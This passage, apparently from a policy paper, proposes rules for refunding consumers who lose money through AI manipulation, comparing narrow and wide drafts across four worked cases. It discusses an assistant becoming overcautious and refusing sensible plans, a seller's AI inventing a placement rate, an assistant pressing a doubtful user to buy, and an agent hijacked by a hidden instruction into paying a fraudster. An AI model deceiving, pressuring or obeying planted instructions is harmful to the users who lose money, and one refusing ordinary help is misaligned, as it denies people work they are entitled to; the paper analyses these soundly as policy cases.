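A loss-sharing rule should say who holds the money while the parties argue. In *Payment services* (October 2026), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a Polish woman who had lost about €700 after entering her bank login on a fake website. It held that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent, but can try to recover the money from her afterwards. The only exception is where the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports its suspicion to the authorities.

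The new EU regulation would partly reverse this. A bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence could take up to 15 business days to investigate before paying.

Immediate refunds would go too far for AI manipulation, because someone has to read the chat first and companies would struggle to recover money from users who had already spent it. But paying first and resolving disputes later works well between companies. The deployer can pay the user once it accepts her claim, then argue with the developer over who bears the loss.

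Users also need somewhere to appeal. The government could extend the Financial Ombudsman Service to cover AI companies or create a separate ombudsman. The existing service has experience with payment disputes, while a new one could hire people who understand chat logs and model tests. Either would need deadlines, and Singapore's framework, for example, allows 21 business days to investigate a simple claim and 45 for a complex one. A growing backlog would show that the trigger is too complicated for the amounts involved.

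### Insurance

The rule could require companies to insure or leave the choice to them. Compulsory insurance would protect users when a small deployer becomes insolvent, and an insurer might check a model more closely than an overstretched regulator could. But requiring insurance would also give insurers a veto over which AI companies can operate.

The insurance market for AI losses is still developing. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling insurance through Lloyd's of London in 2025 against losses caused by AI systems that perform badly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. Insurers worry that one model could cause many losses at once, so they would probably want the limit on refunds for a single update.

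Insurance can also weaken a company's incentive to prevent losses. If the company pays the same premium however its model performs, a refund costs it almost nothing extra. Premiums should fall when test results improve and rise after claims, and an insurer that charges every deployer the same rate probably isn't checking how their models perform. For small deployers, a compulsory pool funded by a levy may be cheaper than separate policies. The pool would need to charge deployers with bad records more, or careful companies would pay for careless ones.

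### Would assistants become too cautious?

A company would have to pay when its assistant encouraged a bad purchase but would earn nothing extra when it encouraged a good one, so the company's safest response would be to have the assistant discourage everyone. People with sensible business plans would lose useful help, and nobody would record that loss because their businesses would never exist.

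Banks already face this trade-off. MAS says that many of the payments banks flag turn out to be legitimate, and that holding payments has inconvenienced some customers. When Singapore passed a law in September 2026 that lets police order banks to disable suspected scam accounts, MPs worried that innocent people could lose access to their money, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026).

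A narrow trigger for refunds reduces the risk that assistants become too cautious. If an assistant explains the main risks and doesn't press a doubtful user, she would not get a refund, even if she goes ahead and loses everything. The rule-maker could also test assistants on the same set of reasonable plans before and after the rule takes effect. If they start refusing to discuss plans they used to help with, the rule is making them too cautious.

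### False claims

A user could stage the evidence by telling an assistant she has doubts and inviting it to persuade her. A few screenshots could hide that request, so the deployer should submit her complete history, including any stored notes. Staging is also expensive if the purchase is real, because the user bears the large excess on speculative purchases.

A partial refund doesn't stop collusion. Suppose a user pays a friend £4,000 for worthless stock and then claims a 60% refund from the AI company. The friend gives her the £4,000 back, and the two have made £2,400. To prevent this, the company should be able to ask for proof of delivery and check that the supplier is independent and charged a market price. Repeated claims involving the same supplier would be a warning sign.

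### Small companies and open-weight models

Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer can't see the conversations, can't correct downloaded copies, and may earn nothing from them. If the developer had to help pay every refund, it might stop releasing models, and small businesses and researchers would lose access to them.

Exempting everyone who uses an open-weight model would be worse, since manipulative sellers would switch to one. Putting the loss on the deployer makes more sense, because it chose the model and can control how the model deals with users. The developer would have to test the model before release and publish the results, and would contribute to the loss only if it failed to do so.

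Small deployers could still find refunds hard to afford. Exempting them would leave their users unprotected, whereas the levy-funded pool would pay those users and spread the cost. If many deployers close after a few claims and reopen under new names, the pool should require each deployer to pay a deposit before it starts operating.

### Respecting bad but free choices

Some people want to put their savings into a business that will probably fail. An assistant that helps them isn't necessarily manipulating them, and a claims handler shouldn't decide which ambitions are worthwhile. Whether a user gets a refund should therefore depend on what the AI did before she paid, and how the purchase turned out should affect only the amount.

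Under a presumption, some people who would have bought the product anyway will still get refunds, and companies will pass part of that cost on to other users. The rule-maker has to weigh this unfairness against leaving manipulated users without a remedy because they can't prove what they would otherwise have done.

### Two complete drafts

The narrow draft below extends existing remedies to deception and hijacked agents. The wide draft also covers pressure and advice from assistants. Consumers and microenterprises can claim under either draft.

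| Term | Narrow draft | Wide draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | APP fraud, a false statement by a seller's AI, or a hidden instruction to an AI agent | APP fraud, or any of the four listed tactics |
| Proof | User proves causation | Causation presumed if the log shows a listed tactic or is missing, unless the company shows otherwise |
| Payers in APP fraud | Sending and receiving payment firms | The same, but they can recover from a platform, deployer or developer that ignored reports |
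| Payer if the seller ran the AI | Seller | Seller |
| Payers if an AI agent paid a fraudster | Agent's supplier and receiving payment firm | The same |
| Payers for advice from an assistant | None | Deployer and developer |
| Split | Equal | A company that alone broke its duty pays everything; otherwise equal |
| Cap per claim | £85,000 | £85,000, with a limit for each faulty update |
| Excess | £100, or nothing if the seller refunds | The same, but 40% for advice on purchases made to earn money |
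| User's care | No refund after gross negligence | The same, and only warnings from outside the chat count |
| Exclusions | Losses refunded elsewhere; purchases the user asked the AI to argue for | The same |
| Disputes | Financial Ombudsman Service, with wider powers | The same, with companies settling their shares after the refund |
| Insurance | Voluntary | Compulsory, with a pool for small deployers |

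The four cases then come out as follows, assuming no user was grossly negligent or vulnerable.

| Case | Refund under the narrow draft | Refund under the wide draft |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, investment fraud | £3,900, with £1,950 from each payment firm | £3,900, which the firms can recover from a company that ignored reports about the chatbot |
| Case 2, invented placement rate | £4,000 from the training company, if the customer proves causation | £4,000 from the training company, unless it rebuts the presumption |
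| Case 2, true statements and repeated pressure | £0 | £4,000 from the training company, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Case 3, encouraging assistant | £0 | £2,400 from the company behind the assistant |
| Case 4, hijacked agent | £3,900, with £1,950 each from the agent's supplier and the receiving payment firm | £3,900 from the agent's supplier |

In Case 4, the wide draft assumes that the supplier had a duty to make its agent confirm new bank details with the owner, and that the receiving firm had done its own checks. The supplier could have prevented the loss with one message. Under the narrow draft, the supplier pays only half the loss, so it has less reason to add the confirmation step.

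The £2,400 in Case 3 assumes that the stock is worthless and that the log records the assistant urging the order after the user expressed doubt. If she resold the stock for £1,000, she would get 60% of the remaining £3,000, or £1,800. If she had planned a £400 trial order before the assistant persuaded her to spend more, and the stock was worthless, she would get 60% of £3,600, or £2,160. If the assistant had only praised her plan and she had never expressed doubt, she would get nothing under either draft, unless the assistant had also told her something false about the stock or its likely returns.

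The wide draft would cost more to run. If a claims handler needed five hours at £40 an hour to read her chats, deciding the claim would cost £200. That is reasonable for a £2,400 refund but too much for a £40 virtual gift. The narrow draft avoids most of this work, but only because it leaves the user in Case 3 with the whole loss.
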